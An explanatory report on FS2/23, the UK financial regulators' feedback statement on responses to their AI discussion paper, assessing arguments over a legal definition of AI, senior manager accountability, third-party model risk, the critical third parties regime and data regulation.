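# FS2/23: Responses to the UK Financial Regulators' Discussion Paper on AI and Machine Learning

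## What is FS2/23, and how far can its summary be relied on?

The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) summarises what 54 firms, trade bodies and other organisations told the UK's financial regulators about artificial intelligence (AI). The Bank issued it on 26 October 2023 jointly with two other regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A year earlier they had opened the discussion with the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), a paper with 19 questions on how they should regulate AI, including machine learning, the branch of AI in which a model learns its rules from data. The FCA's *FS23/6* (2023) is the same feedback statement under the FCA's own numbering.

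The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, looks after monetary and financial stability and supervises the payment systems and clearing houses that other firms depend on. The PRA, which is part of the Bank, has to keep banks, insurers and major investment firms safe and sound and protect insurance policyholders. It regulates about 1,330 firms, according to a letter to ministers from two of the Bank's deputy governors (Woods and Breeden, 2024). The FCA is responsible for consumer protection, market integrity and competition. A loan model that discriminates is therefore mainly a matter for the FCA, while one that leaves a bank short of capital is mainly a matter for the PRA.

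Regulators publish discussion papers early in rule-making to stimulate debate where they are considering rules or expectations, as Dave Ramsden of the Bank and Jessica Rusu of the FCA explained in their foreword to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022). A discussion paper contains no draft rules; those come in a consultation paper, such as the PRA's CP6/22 of June 2022, which proposed principles for model risk management (the controls by which a bank identifies, tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on). A feedback statement reports the replies to a discussion paper. When the FCA (2023) summarised the replies to a paper on Big Tech firms entering finance, it also set out its actions and next steps, but FS2/23 sets out neither.

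### From the 2019 survey to the discussion paper

The work began with a questionnaire that the Bank of England and the FCA sent to almost 300 firms, 106 of which replied. The Bank's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019) reported that two thirds of respondents already used machine learning in some form. Respondents did not regard regulation as a barrier, though some wanted more guidance on how to interpret existing rules. The Bank and the FCA also announced plans for a group that would bring regulators and industry together.

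That group was the AI Public-Private Forum, which first met in October 2020 and ran for a year. The Bank and the FCA chose its 21 members from more than 100 applicants. The Bank's list of members includes people from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Mastercard, Visa, Credit Suisse and Aviva. Two members came from research institutions (the Alan Turing Institute and University College London), and none came from a consumer group. Members spoke for themselves, and the final report of February 2022 carried a disclaimer that it should not be taken as a sign of future policy. Members asked regulators to clarify existing rules without being too prescriptive, and to provide illustrative case studies. A group drawn largely from industry had therefore already said much of what respondents would say a year later.

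DP5/22 followed on 11 October 2022. On the same day the regulators published a second survey, the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), to which 71 of 168 firms had replied. Of these, 72% were using or developing machine learning. Almost half now said PRA or FCA rules constrained them, and a quarter attributed this to a lack of clarity in the existing rules. The two surveys had different samples, so the apparent change in firms' views since 2019 is only suggestive. The 2022 sample also leaned towards larger firms and included no small fintech companies or start-ups.

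### What the regulators asked

The central question of DP5/22 was whether regulators can manage AI by clarifying the existing framework or need a new approach. The regulators already leaned towards clarification. In the foreword, they described their approach as "largely limited to clarifying" how current rules apply and filling any gaps, so respondents who wanted something new were arguing against the regulators' stated approach.

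Of the 19 questions, two are about the definition of AI. Five are about its benefits and risks, including which ones the regulators should prioritise and how AI might affect people with protected characteristics (such as race, sex or disability). The other twelve are about regulation: where current rules need clarifying or extending, where they create obstacles, and who in a firm should be responsible for AI.

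The questions are based on a division of AI risk into data, models and governance, which the regulators took from the Forum. These three are stages in a chain. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which borrowers will default. If the training data contain errors or leave out some kinds of borrower, the model learns the wrong patterns. The model can add faults of its own, because its performance may degrade as conditions change from those in the training data, and it may be too complex for anyone to explain. Governance, the last stage, concerns whether somebody is clearly responsible for the model and whether the board knows enough to challenge it. If nobody catches the fault, the bank may turn away good customers or hold the wrong amount of capital. The same kind of data error in a trading system could unsettle a market.

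Three parts of the existing framework come up again and again in the replies.

Technology-neutral rules apply to an activity or outcome whatever technology a firm uses. For example, a lender must treat an applicant fairly whether a clerk or a neural network makes the decision. But as Woods and Breeden put it, "technology-agnostic does not mean technology-blind", and the regulators reserve the right to issue guidance on a particular technology, as the FCA did for cloud computing.

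The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) makes named individuals answerable for defined areas of a financial firm. If the firm breaches the rules in one of these areas, the regulators can act against the senior manager responsible, provided they can show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. No senior role under the regime is specific to AI.

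The Consumer Duty is a set of FCA rules requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. For example, if a firm's AI model leads to different prices for different groups, the firm should be able to explain and justify the difference. The Duty took effect only on 31 July 2023, so respondents to DP5/22 had not yet worked under it.

### The ten findings

The regulators drew ten key points from the replies. As they report it in FS2/23, respondents thought that:

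1. A regulatory definition of AI would not be useful, and approaches based on principles or risks would serve better.
2. AI changes quickly, so regulators could maintain "live" guidance and update it periodically.
3. Regulators should keep engaging with industry, perhaps on the model of the AI Public-Private Forum.
4. The regulation of AI is complex and fragmented, and regulators at home and abroad should coordinate more.
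5. Data regulation is especially fragmented, and closer alignment would help with fairness, bias and protected characteristics.
6. Regulation and supervision should focus on consumer outcomes, particularly fairness.
7. The growing use of third-party models and data is a concern, and more guidance would help.
8. Firms could reduce AI risk by joining up their business units, above all their data management and model risk teams.
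9. The principles in CP6/22, which the PRA has since issued as SS1/23, are sufficient for AI model risk, though some areas need strengthening or clarifying.
10. Firms' existing governance structures, and frameworks such as the SM&CR, are sufficient to address AI risks.

### Who replied, and who did the counting

Industry bodies sent almost a quarter of the 54 responses and banks a further fifth, or roughly 24 in total. But the number of responses doesn't show how many firms hold a view. UK Finance (2023), the trade body for banking and finance, represents more than 300 firms and sent one reply. It said that the right metrics depend on whether a system processes "personal, commercial, market or other data". The same phrase appears in FS2/23, where the regulators attribute the point to "one respondent". If that respondent is UK Finance, as seems very likely, then "one respondent" can mean a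 body representing hundreds of firms. A bank's view could also be counted twice, because banks could reply in their own name as well as through their trade body.

The regulators had invited academics and civil society organisations to respond. The introduction to FS2/23 describes the respondents too narrowly, as "regulated firms, trade bodies, and non-financial businesses". The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, sent a four-page letter. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute (2023), a research charity, sent *Money and Mental Health's response to the Bank of England/Financial Conduct Authority*. Professional bodies also replied, including the IFoA (2023), which represents actuaries, and the Law Society of Scotland (2023). PwC's *Regulators assess AI discussion paper feedback* (2023), a briefing for firms, includes consumer associations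 and technology providers in its list of respondents. Neither PwC's list nor the regulators' description mentions academics.

Few respondents represented consumers, and FS2/23 may not fully reflect their views. The regulators found "no significant divergence of opinion between sectors", which is true on some points. The Financial Services Consumer Panel agreed with UK Finance that AI needs no separate regime and that outcomes should be the test, but the two disagreed on accountability. The Panel did not believe the SM&CR as it stood was sufficient and wanted a senior manager role specific to AI, which UK Finance thought inappropriate. The body of FS2/23 records that some respondents favoured giving a senior manager a specific responsibility for AI, but the tenth key point reads as though everyone was content with the existing arrangements. The Panel also chose not to answer the numbered questions,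 so it is unclear where, or whether, the regulators counted its view.

FS2/23 omits other points entirely. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute warned that AI's benefits for vulnerable customers were unlikely to reach a mass market without intervention. It cited open banking, the scheme that lets customers share their account data with other firms, whose promised benefits for vulnerable customers had not materialised at scale. FS2/23 mentions open banking once, as something that could improve access to data and help competition. The regulators acknowledge that they left out some comments because of the volume, but omitting this warning makes the responses seem less worried than they were.

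The regulators also never give numbers for "most", "many" and "some", although they do count small groups ("two respondents", "three respondents"). Not everyone answered every question, and FS2/23 doesn't include the number of responses to each. If 20 organisations answered a question and 11 agreed, "most respondents" could fairly describe about a fifth of the 54. Because the regulators anonymised the replies, readers can check this only against the few that organisations published themselves.

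The regulators also chose the themes, as they say openly, and in places their influence on the summary is visible. In the body, they write that respondents "welcomed" the expectations in SS1/23. But the PRA published SS1/23 in May 2023, three months after the deadline for replies, so anyone who replied on time can only have seen the draft, CP6/22. Two of the ten key points, on "live" guidance and on bringing data and model risk teams together, have no paragraph in the body explaining who argued for them or why. None of this suggests bad faith, but the ten points are the regulators' summary of their own summary, so the body is safer to cite.

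FS2/23 is best read as a catalogue of arguments. It is good evidence of what organised industry wanted in early 2023 and a fair guide to the objections, but it is poor evidence of how many people held any given view and even weaker evidence of what consumers thought.

### No policy, and hardly any generative AI

The regulators state that FS2/23 contains no policy proposals and does not signal how they are considering current or future ones, so its publication on 26 October 2023 changed nothing for firms. A bank cannot cite it as permission to go without an AI policy, and the statement that "a regulatory definition of AI would not be useful" reports respondents' views. Cleary Gottlieb's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector* (2023), a client memorandum written four days later, still treats the two papers as important indicators of where regulation might go.

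The regulators had said they would use all the responses. Six months after FS2/23 was published, the deputy governors Woods and Breeden told ministers in a letter that the Bank and the PRA believed their framework was well equipped to capture firms' use of AI, and that the feedback to DP5/22 "confirms this". The feedback is weak evidence for that, because much of it came from the firms that the framework governs and from their trade bodies, and their satisfaction with the rules doesn't show that the rules work. The letter also names four areas in which the Bank and the PRA were exploring further clarification, so the deputy governors were not treating the matter as closed.

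The timing of the consultation also limits FS2/23. DP5/22 came out seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and responses closed on 10 February 2023, about ten weeks after the release. DP5/22 described uses of AI such as money-laundering checks, credit modelling, insurance pricing and trading signals, and none of its 19 questions mentions generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. FS2/23 covers generative AI in two paragraphs. Respondents said that criminals could use it to make deepfakes for fraud, that firms might adopt it quickly, and that people could be harmed by trusting its invented answers as financial advice. They added that its risks were not yet fully understood.

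## Did respondents want a legal definition of AI or a senior manager responsible for it?

Most respondents wanted neither a legal definition of AI nor a new duty for a senior manager to be responsible for it. They had good reasons for opposing a definition, although the regulators had supplied most of them. Their case against the new duty was weaker, and some of their answers to other questions undercut it.

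### What a definition would be for

FS2/23 describes two ways authorities have distinguished AI from other software. The EU's draft AI Act includes a legal definition, while the UK government's white paper lists AI's key characteristics. In the discussion paper, DP5/22, the regulators asked whether they should add a definition of AI for financial services to their rulebooks "to underpin specific rules and regulatory requirements".

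The discussion paper gave arguments for and against a legal definition of AI before asking for respondents' views. A definition would give firms and regulators a common language, help regulators respond to AI in a uniform way, and make it easier to tell whether a rule covers a particular use. But it might soon become outdated because AI develops so quickly. A broad definition would make rules imprecise and disproportionate, while a narrow one would miss systems that should be covered. Firms would also have a reason to misclassify their systems to escape oversight.

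Most respondents opposed a definition of AI. They said that it would date quickly, that it could be too broad or too narrow, and that it would invite regulatory arbitrage, which here means arranging a system so that it falls just outside the rules. The regulators had already listed these three reasons. Respondents added a fourth, that a definition could conflict with technology-neutral regulation, but the regulators had explained their technology-neutral approach earlier in the same chapter. Agreement with arguments that the regulators had just laid out is weaker evidence than unprompted agreement, though the objections may still be right.

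In its published reply, *Bank of England Discussion Paper DP5/22 Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) argued that a definition of AI that listed today's algorithms could be out of date within a couple of years. An over-specific definition could also create loopholes. But the IFoA conceded that a regulator has to describe what AI regulation covers, so it proposed a "simple, broad principles-based description" of AI, perhaps built around the outcomes regulators want and the problems they want to avoid.

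The difference between this and a definition is unclear. If a description in a rulebook decides which systems a rule covers, firms' lawyers will read it as a definition. The IFoA could fairly be counted on either side, and outsiders cannot tell where the regulators counted it.

### Models that are opaque but not AI

An example in DP5/22 helps test these objections. The regulators say some conventional models may be as complex and hard to explain as AI, and they name two. Insurers classify risks with generalised linear models, which combine weighted factors, such as a driver's age and postcode, into a prediction. Banks work out how much capital they need with internal ratings-based models, which estimate how likely borrowers are to default.

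Suppose the regulators required firms to explain the decisions of AI systems to customers, and defined AI as models that revise their own parameters as they learn. A car insurer using a linear model too complex to understand would be exempt, even though its customers would find its decisions as hard to follow as those of a rival's neural network. A wider definition could cover too much. The Bank and the FCA had earlier described AI as computer systems able to perform "tasks which previously required human intelligence". Pricing insurance once took human judgement, so that description would include the linear model and, read literally, a pocket calculator.

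The objection about breadth holds up very well in this example. The objection about arbitrage does too, because an insurer could avoid the obligation by replacing its neural network with a sprawling linear model that is still mostly opaque. The example doesn't support the objection that definitions become outdated, because these techniques are old.

Besides opacity, the regulators are concerned that some AI models learn continuously, whereas a conventional model's parameters stay fixed until somebody changes them. A rule about continuous learning would have to identify the models that do it, but it could describe the feature ("any model that updates itself in use") without using the word AI.

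UK regulators already define some terms and leave others to firms. The PRA expects banks to set their own definition of a model and keep an inventory, and expects firms that trade by algorithm to define "algorithm" for themselves. But "algorithmic trading" has a regulatory definition and its own rules, so the regulators' approach is not entirely technology-neutral.

The respondents who wanted a definition thought it might stop firms misinterpreting requirements or applying them inconsistently. A few others favoured a broad definition but not one for finance alone, and some of them noted that a finance-only definition would add to the complexity where countries define AI differently. Some said that if regulators make AI-specific rules, firms will need a definition to know which activities those rules cover.

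The conditional answer is probably the best, and it explains much of the disagreement. A definition does little harm if no rule depends on it, because nobody gains by avoiding it and it neither requires nor forbids any technology. But when a burdensome rule applies to whatever meets the definition, firms have a strong incentive to fall outside it. Many respondents who rejected a definition were in effect rejecting the AI-specific rules it would support, which the question had mentioned.

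### Principles, outcomes and risk tiers

When the regulators asked what could work without a definition of AI, most respondents suggested a technology-neutral approach based on principles and outcomes. A principle is a broad duty, such as the FCA's requirement that a firm take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively. The firm has to work out what the duty means for each system. An outcomes-based rule, such as the Consumer Duty's requirement of fair value, focuses on what the customer gets, whatever kind of model set the price. Both approaches would apply to the insurer's linear model.

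Respondents added that controls should be proportionate to the risk of each application. Even those who supported technology neutrality recognised that some risks or uses might need targeted guidance or intervention.

Several respondents saw value in the draft EU AI Act, which set requirements for uses of AI according to their risk tier (unacceptable, high, and low or minimal). One thought this would help firms classify their systems consistently and concentrate on the riskier ones. A tiered approach still needs a definition of AI to determine which systems it covers.

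Another respondent made the more serious objection that the draft Act judged risk only by impact on humans, which might be the wrong criterion for a prudential regulator. For example, a trading algorithm doesn't decide who gets a loan, so it might not count as high risk, yet a faulty one could ruin the firm that runs it or unsettle a whole market. This is a strong objection, because preventing that kind of harm is a large part of what the PRA and the Bank are for. As the respondent suggested it might, the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 leaves algorithmic trading off its high-risk list, which includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. UK regulators who wanted risk tiers would need at least one more criterion, such as the damage a failure could do to the firm or the market.

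Another respondent wanted any new framework to fit with existing sector rules and cited a complaint from the trade body MedTech Europe that the draft Act duplicated parts of the EU's regulations on medical devices.

So far the FCA's position matches the majority's. The regulator will not write a bespoke AI rulebook, according to *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May on the FCA's review of AI in retail finance. In October 2026 Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI despite its risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). If there are no AI-specific rules, no definition is needed to set their scope.

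### Who already answers for AI

The regulators argued in DP5/22 that the SM&CR covers AI even without a dedicated Senior Management Function (SMF), the regime's term for a senior role. The chief operations function (SMF24) is responsible for a firm's technology systems, and the chief risk function (SMF4) for the overall management of its risk controls. A firm must also ensure that at least one senior manager has overall responsibility for each of its activities, business areas and management functions, including any AI used there.

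If a bank uses a model to approve mortgages, the executive in charge of mortgages answers for the lending, the chief operations officer (SMF24) for the system, and the chief risk officer (SMF4) for the risk controls. The board remains collectively responsible.

These arrangements apply to the banks and insurers that the PRA authorises and to "enhanced" firms, broadly the largest and most complex of those that the FCA alone regulates. They do not apply to "core" or "limited scope" firms, which have senior managers but no SMF24 or SMF4, and which are not required to put somebody in overall charge of every activity. A small lender could therefore run its business on a bought-in AI model without any one person being responsible for it. The respondents' view that existing responsibilities were enough fits banks and insurers better than it fits such a lender.

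The gap has since widened slightly. The FCA (2026) raised some of the thresholds for enhanced status by 30% from 10 July 2026, so a firm can now grow larger before the overall responsibility rule applies to it.

### A new duty, not a new role

In DP5/22, the regulators raised the possibility of a dedicated SMF for AI, which would be a new senior role, and a Prescribed Responsibility for AI, which would be a new duty for someone already in a senior role. Question 13 covered only the Prescribed Responsibility, so a "no" to it is weak evidence of what respondents thought about a dedicated role.

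The regulators also wrote that AI had arguably not yet become material or pervasive enough to justify either change. But they cited guidance from IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, which recommends that regulators consider requiring firms to designate senior managers to oversee AI from development through to monitoring. The guidance also calls for someone suitably senior to sign off each system's first deployment and any substantial update.

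Most respondents opposed creating a new senior manager responsibility for AI. Several argued that a firm may use AI in too many ways for a single responsibility to cover, or that existing Prescribed Responsibilities already cover it. If they do not, firms could add AI to a senior manager's "statement of responsibilities", which sets out what the manager answers for. Many wanted accountability to stay with the local owners of AI, and some thought that a duty specific to AI would not be technology-neutral. Two worried that the duty would probably fall to the holder of SMF24, the Chief Operations function, and overburden them.

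The IFoA raised the breadth of the role as a problem, since one person at an insurer would need a span of control covering sales, marketing, claims, underwriting and pricing. It suggested guidelines for senior managers as an alternative, and noted that chief data officers and data privacy officers have a role in governing AI.

The argument from breadth is less convincing because two senior managers already have firm-wide responsibilities: the SMF24 holder for technology and the SMF4 holder for risk controls. A senior manager could be responsible for whether the firm has a sound process for AI (an up-to-date list of its systems, tests before launch, somebody able to switch them off) without being responsible for every model output.

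The argument about local ownership is stronger. If one executive is responsible for AI, the head of mortgages may stop asking difficult questions about the mortgage model. But respondents offered a way round this in their answers to question 12, on governance structures. Some wanted a central AI function or committee, while others wanted local business areas to stay accountable, and the regulators noted in FS2/23 that a firm might have both.

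The worry about SMF24 is also weaker now at firms that only the FCA regulates. Since July 2026, the FCA has let these firms give any Prescribed Responsibility to an SMF18, a senior manager who has overall responsibility for part of the business but holds no other senior role. An enhanced firm would therefore have more choice about who took on an AI duty.

Respondents who favoured a Prescribed Responsibility thought it would create an incentive for meaningful accountability. The SM&CR supports this view, because the threat of enforcement against a senior manager is most credible when everyone knows whose area the failure was in. If three executives share responsibility for a mortgage model, each can blame the other two. Two respondents added that the senior manager could be a helpful single point of contact for regulators.

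Firms also appeared to find the existing split of responsibilities unclear. The AI Public-Private Forum had reported uncertainty about it, and when the regulators asked which rules needed clarifying, several respondents wanted to know who within a firm is accountable for AI. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing duties settle the matter.

### Is existing governance sufficient?

Most respondents to question 12 said that firms' governance structures were already sufficient for AI or that firms were adapting them to make them sufficient. In their tenth key point, the regulators report that the structures "are sufficient to address AI risks" but don't mention the adaptations.

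When the regulators asked which risks to prioritise, respondents suggested that insufficient oversight was the main governance risk for firms. Some said that firms may lack the skills and experience to oversee AI properly, and were more concerned about this because firms were buying more AI software from outside. Respondents also warned that experts who understand the latest models could be in short supply.

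These answers are partly compatible, because a firm can have the right committees and reporting lines but nobody in them who can tell when a model has gone wrong. The suggestions under question 12 fit this reading, since some respondents wanted AI expertise or oversight at board or senior management level and a few wanted data scientists in audit and compliance.

The IFoA expected that many firms could readily adapt their structures, but that their risk, compliance and audit teams would make sure AI governance was adequate before the firms materially extended their use of AI. It said staff starting AI projects should have relevant training, including in ethics, and that smaller firms might need more support.

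But governance is not sufficient if nobody is qualified to carry it out. The responses support only the narrower claim that most firms do not need to change their organisational structure for AI, not the tenth key point as the regulators worded it.

### Senior managers and AI in late 2026

The FCA still relies on the general regime, and in July 2026 it called its reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime "critical" to keeping pace with AI. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), another law firm briefing, reports that both will remain unchanged, though the firm expects clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. Sheldon Mills, who led the review and had co-signed the foreword to DP5/22, said the framework assumed that people make and approve decisions, with named individuals accountable for them, and that "AI changes this," as Healthcare & Protection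 reported.

Rundle (2026) argued in a November opinion piece for Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, that AI exposes a gap in senior management accountability and that the FCA's recent examples of good practice do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

The regulators are trying to make the SM&CR lighter. On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the PRA opened consultations on a second phase of reform, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). They propose to abolish the Certification Regime, under which firms certify staff below senior manager level whose jobs could do significant harm. For some senior management functions, firms would notify the regulators of an appointment instead of seeking approval first. The FCA estimates that the changes would cut firms' annual compliance costs by £229.9 million, or about 53%. None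 of the proposals that EconoTimes reports is about AI.

Both changes would still narrow the regulators' options on AI. In DP5/22, they had raised the possibility of a certification function for people who develop or deploy AI, similar to the one for people who approve, amend or monitor trading algorithms. Abolishing the Certification Regime would rule that out, although firms would still have to check that relevant employees are competent. The regulators had also suggested asking about AI when they interview candidates for senior management functions, but they may not interview a candidate if the firm only has to notify them of the appointment.

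The FCA acknowledges that it could have less information and fewer preventive tools. It cites as safeguards firms' continuing duties and the accountability rules that would still bind senior managers in post. But lawyers warn in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that unsuitable people could get through. The consultations close on 22 January 2027, and the FCA expects to issue final requirements in the first half of that year. Implementation would follow in the second half, if Parliament passes the Financial Services and Markets Bill in time.

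## What worried respondents about third-party models, data and overlapping regulators?

Respondents doubted that firms knew enough about how the models they bought worked, and a senior manager can answer for a model only if the firm understands it. They also thought that data rules were fragmented and that regulators needed to coordinate more. The concern about suppliers has proved the most justified, because firms depend on them more than they did in 2023 and the oversight regime that began in July 2026 deals with only part of the problem.

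### A bank buys a credit model

According to the Bank of England's feedback statement, respondents said that third-party suppliers do not always give firms enough information to govern their products effectively. A firm might then not understand the model or its data, and might have too little control over problems such as bias. For example, a bank that buys an off-the-shelf model to score loan applicants needs to know which borrowers the supplier used to train it, how well it predicts default among people like the bank's own customers, and who has checked it. The supplier may regard much of this as a trade secret.

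Respondents wanted suppliers to provide evidence of their products' responsible development, independent validation and ongoing governance, so that firms would have enough information to assess the risks themselves.

Better disclosure wouldn't help every buyer. Some respondents said that not all firms had the expertise for due diligence on third-party AI. A validation report is little use to a bank if none of its staff can tell whether the test sample resembles its customers. Some respondents also saw difficulties with open-source models. A bank can inspect a model it downloads for free, but may have no supplier to question or hold to a contract.

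Some respondents suggested that the regulators should ensure firms provide enough explainability and accountability when they use third-party models. On its own, this requirement seems to fall on the wrong party, because a bank cannot explain what its supplier has not told it. It could still work indirectly if suppliers had to disclose more in order to sell to banks. A large bank could negotiate that disclosure more easily than a small one.

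### When many firms buy the same model

Respondents also feared that third-party models would make firms behave alike, leading to herding or digital collusion. For example, suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 5% of creditworthy applicants. All three will reject about one good applicant in 8,000 if their errors are unrelated (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), but one in 20 if they use the same model in the same way. Real lenders' errors are never wholly unrelated, so the true difference would be smaller. In a trading market, firms whose models respond to a signal in the same way may all sell at once and push the price down further.

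A shared supplier can also stop working. The regulators had warned in DP5/22 that a critical supplier could become a single point of failure for many firms and markets if it suffered an operational failure or cyberattack. An outage at a shared cloud service may leave lenders unable to lend at all, whereas a faulty shared model lets them continue making poor lending decisions. The two problems also need different remedies, because a backup data centre would not fix a faulty model.

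The evidence on dependence on third parties is now much better than it was in 2023. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth AI survey it has run with the FCA, and 196 firms replied. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Among systems that firms rated highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

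Firms rated only about 7% of their systems highly material, so the 53% describes a small group, though failures in that group would matter most. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, so their buying habits strongly affect the results. The regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier surveys, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) noted.

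The survey supports the respondents' complaint about opacity more directly. Wraight reported that only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had built themselves, and that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Vendor assurance may include independent test results, but few firms seem able to judge a supplier's claims for themselves. About a third named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI. Critical third-party dependencies are a high or severe concern for 40% of firms now, and for 63% when they look one to three years ahead.

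The FCA heard something similar from about 140 firms during 2025. It published the results in April 2026 and called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fit the firms' own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The FCA added no new expectations and said it was publishing the findings to help firms strengthen their capabilities. This was a modest answer to respondents who had asked for more clarity on third-party vendors.

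### What the critical third parties regime covers

Respondents pointed to the regulators' separate discussion paper, DP3/22, on overseeing critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the regulators powers over these suppliers. The regulators' detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only once the Treasury designates it. The Treasury designated none for 18 months.

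The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the specific companies through which Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle serve this market. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

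HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) explains that the regulators can now gather information from these suppliers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. The suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate openly with the regulators and client firms, particularly during major incidents. These measures address the concern about a single point of failure fairly well, at least for cloud computing. In the 2026 survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

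The regime does much less for the bank with the credit model. Oversight covers only the resilience of the services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), and firms remain responsible for due diligence, risk management and contingency planning. A supplier could keep its service running while the model on it rejected the wrong applicants. The regulators' description of the regime mentions no duty on a supplier to tell the bank how it trained or validated a model. The regime also does little about herding, which can happen without an outage.

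In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first list includes the big cloud providers but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models, but oversight covers only the systemic services they provide to the financial sector.

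The case for adding model developers depends partly on how concentrated their market is. In the 2024 survey, the top three providers accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers but only 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. Those figures support starting with cloud computing, but they predate much of the growth in generative AI, which made up 56% of reported systems in 2026.

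The regulators are still developing the regime for critical third parties and are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing them (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

### Do model risk rules reach bought models?

The PRA's principles for model risk management do reach models that a bank buys. Under the draft, CP6/22, they would apply to all types of model that inform key business decisions, including AI models and those from outside vendors. There are five principles, and the bank with the credit model would apply them roughly as follows:

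1. **Model identification and risk classification.** The bank enters the model in its inventory and rates how much harm it could do.
2. **Governance.** The bank decides who owns the model, who approves its use and what its policies require.
3. **Development, implementation and use.** The bank satisfies itself that the data and design suit the purpose, and that staff use the model only for that purpose.
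4. **Independent validation.** People who neither built nor chose the model test it and challenge its assumptions.
5. **Model risk mitigants.** The bank limits the damage from a weak model, for instance by restricting its use or adding a margin for error.

A secretive supplier causes the most trouble under the third and fourth principles. The bank can list the model, appoint an owner and cap its use without knowing much about how it works. It can also compare the model's scores with what borrowers later do. But if the supplier will not describe the training data, the bank cannot check whether they suited the purpose.

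The body of FS2/23 doesn't record why respondents considered these principles sufficient for AI. A likely reason is that the principles cover a model's whole life and don't depend on the technique behind it. None of the discussion paper's 19 questions asked whether the principles were sufficient. The PRA had asked that in CP6/22, so the replies to that consultation would be better evidence.

Some respondents who wanted more clarity raised the risk that users of off-the-shelf models would not understand what could go wrong in deployment. Others asked how to assess and rate the risk of an AI model. One respondent proposed tying the ratings to the PRA's definition of an "important business service", broadly a service whose disruption could seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. Firms would then not need two scales, but the ratings could misjudge a credit model. Suspending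 new loans for a few days might do little harm, so the model could be rated low risk even though a biased one could treat applicants unfairly for years without disrupting the service.

The requests for clarity now look better founded than the view that the model risk principles are sufficient. In the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents named applying these principles to vendors' models as a governance difficulty, and no other difficulty was more common. Firms may accept the principles but still not know how to follow them when the supplier holds the evidence.

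The principles also cover fewer firms than the PRA first proposed. CP6/22 would have applied to all UK-incorporated banks, building societies and PRA-designated investment firms. The final statement, SS1/23, applies only to those with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Most small banks don't have this permission, and neither version covers insurers or firms that only the FCA regulates. The principles may therefore be enough for a large bank with its own validation team, but they don't bind many of the smaller firms that are least able to examine what they buy.

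### Why respondents blamed the data

Most respondents thought AI's harms to consumers came mainly from data. Records of past lending may reflect discrimination, which a model trained on them will tend to repeat. The regulators explained in DP5/22 that removing race or sex from the data doesn't solve this, because other details can stand in for them. A postcode, for example, may reveal much about ethnicity.

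This diagnosis is right about many harms but leaves out others. For example, an insurer could use complete and accurate data to find customers who never switch, then charge them more. The fault would lie in what the insurer uses the model for. Reducing bias in the data, respondents' main remedy, wouldn't help those customers, but checking the outcomes they receive, which some respondents also suggested, might.

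Most respondents who answered the question on data regulation found parts of it inadequate for AI. Some pointed to the rules on data access, protection and privacy, and others to those on quality and management. DP5/22 itself shows how piecemeal the rules are:

| Rules | What they cover |
|---|---|
| UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and Data Protection Act 2018 | Personal data only |
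| BCBS 239, a set of principles from the Basel Committee of banking supervisors | How systemically important banks aggregate their risk data |
| Basel's revised market risk standard | Market risk data only |
| Rules implementing Solvency II, the insurance capital regime | Data behind insurers' technical provisions (the sums set aside for claims) and internal models |
| Payment Services Regulations 2017 | Security and quality of data transfers to third parties |
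| Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation | Trade data |

Suppose the mid-sized bank's model combines applicants' records with local house prices. UK GDPR protects the applicants' records. None of the rules in the table sets a standard for the house prices, because they are not personal data and the bank is not systemically important. The bank still has general duties to control its risks, but these don't specify how complete or current the prices must be.

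Respondents argued for an industry-wide standard for data quality and called its absence a potential legal gap. A single threshold would be hard to set, since data good enough for detecting fraud may be too incomplete for setting capital requirements. Aligning the regulators' data definitions and taxonomies, which many respondents requested, seems more achievable.

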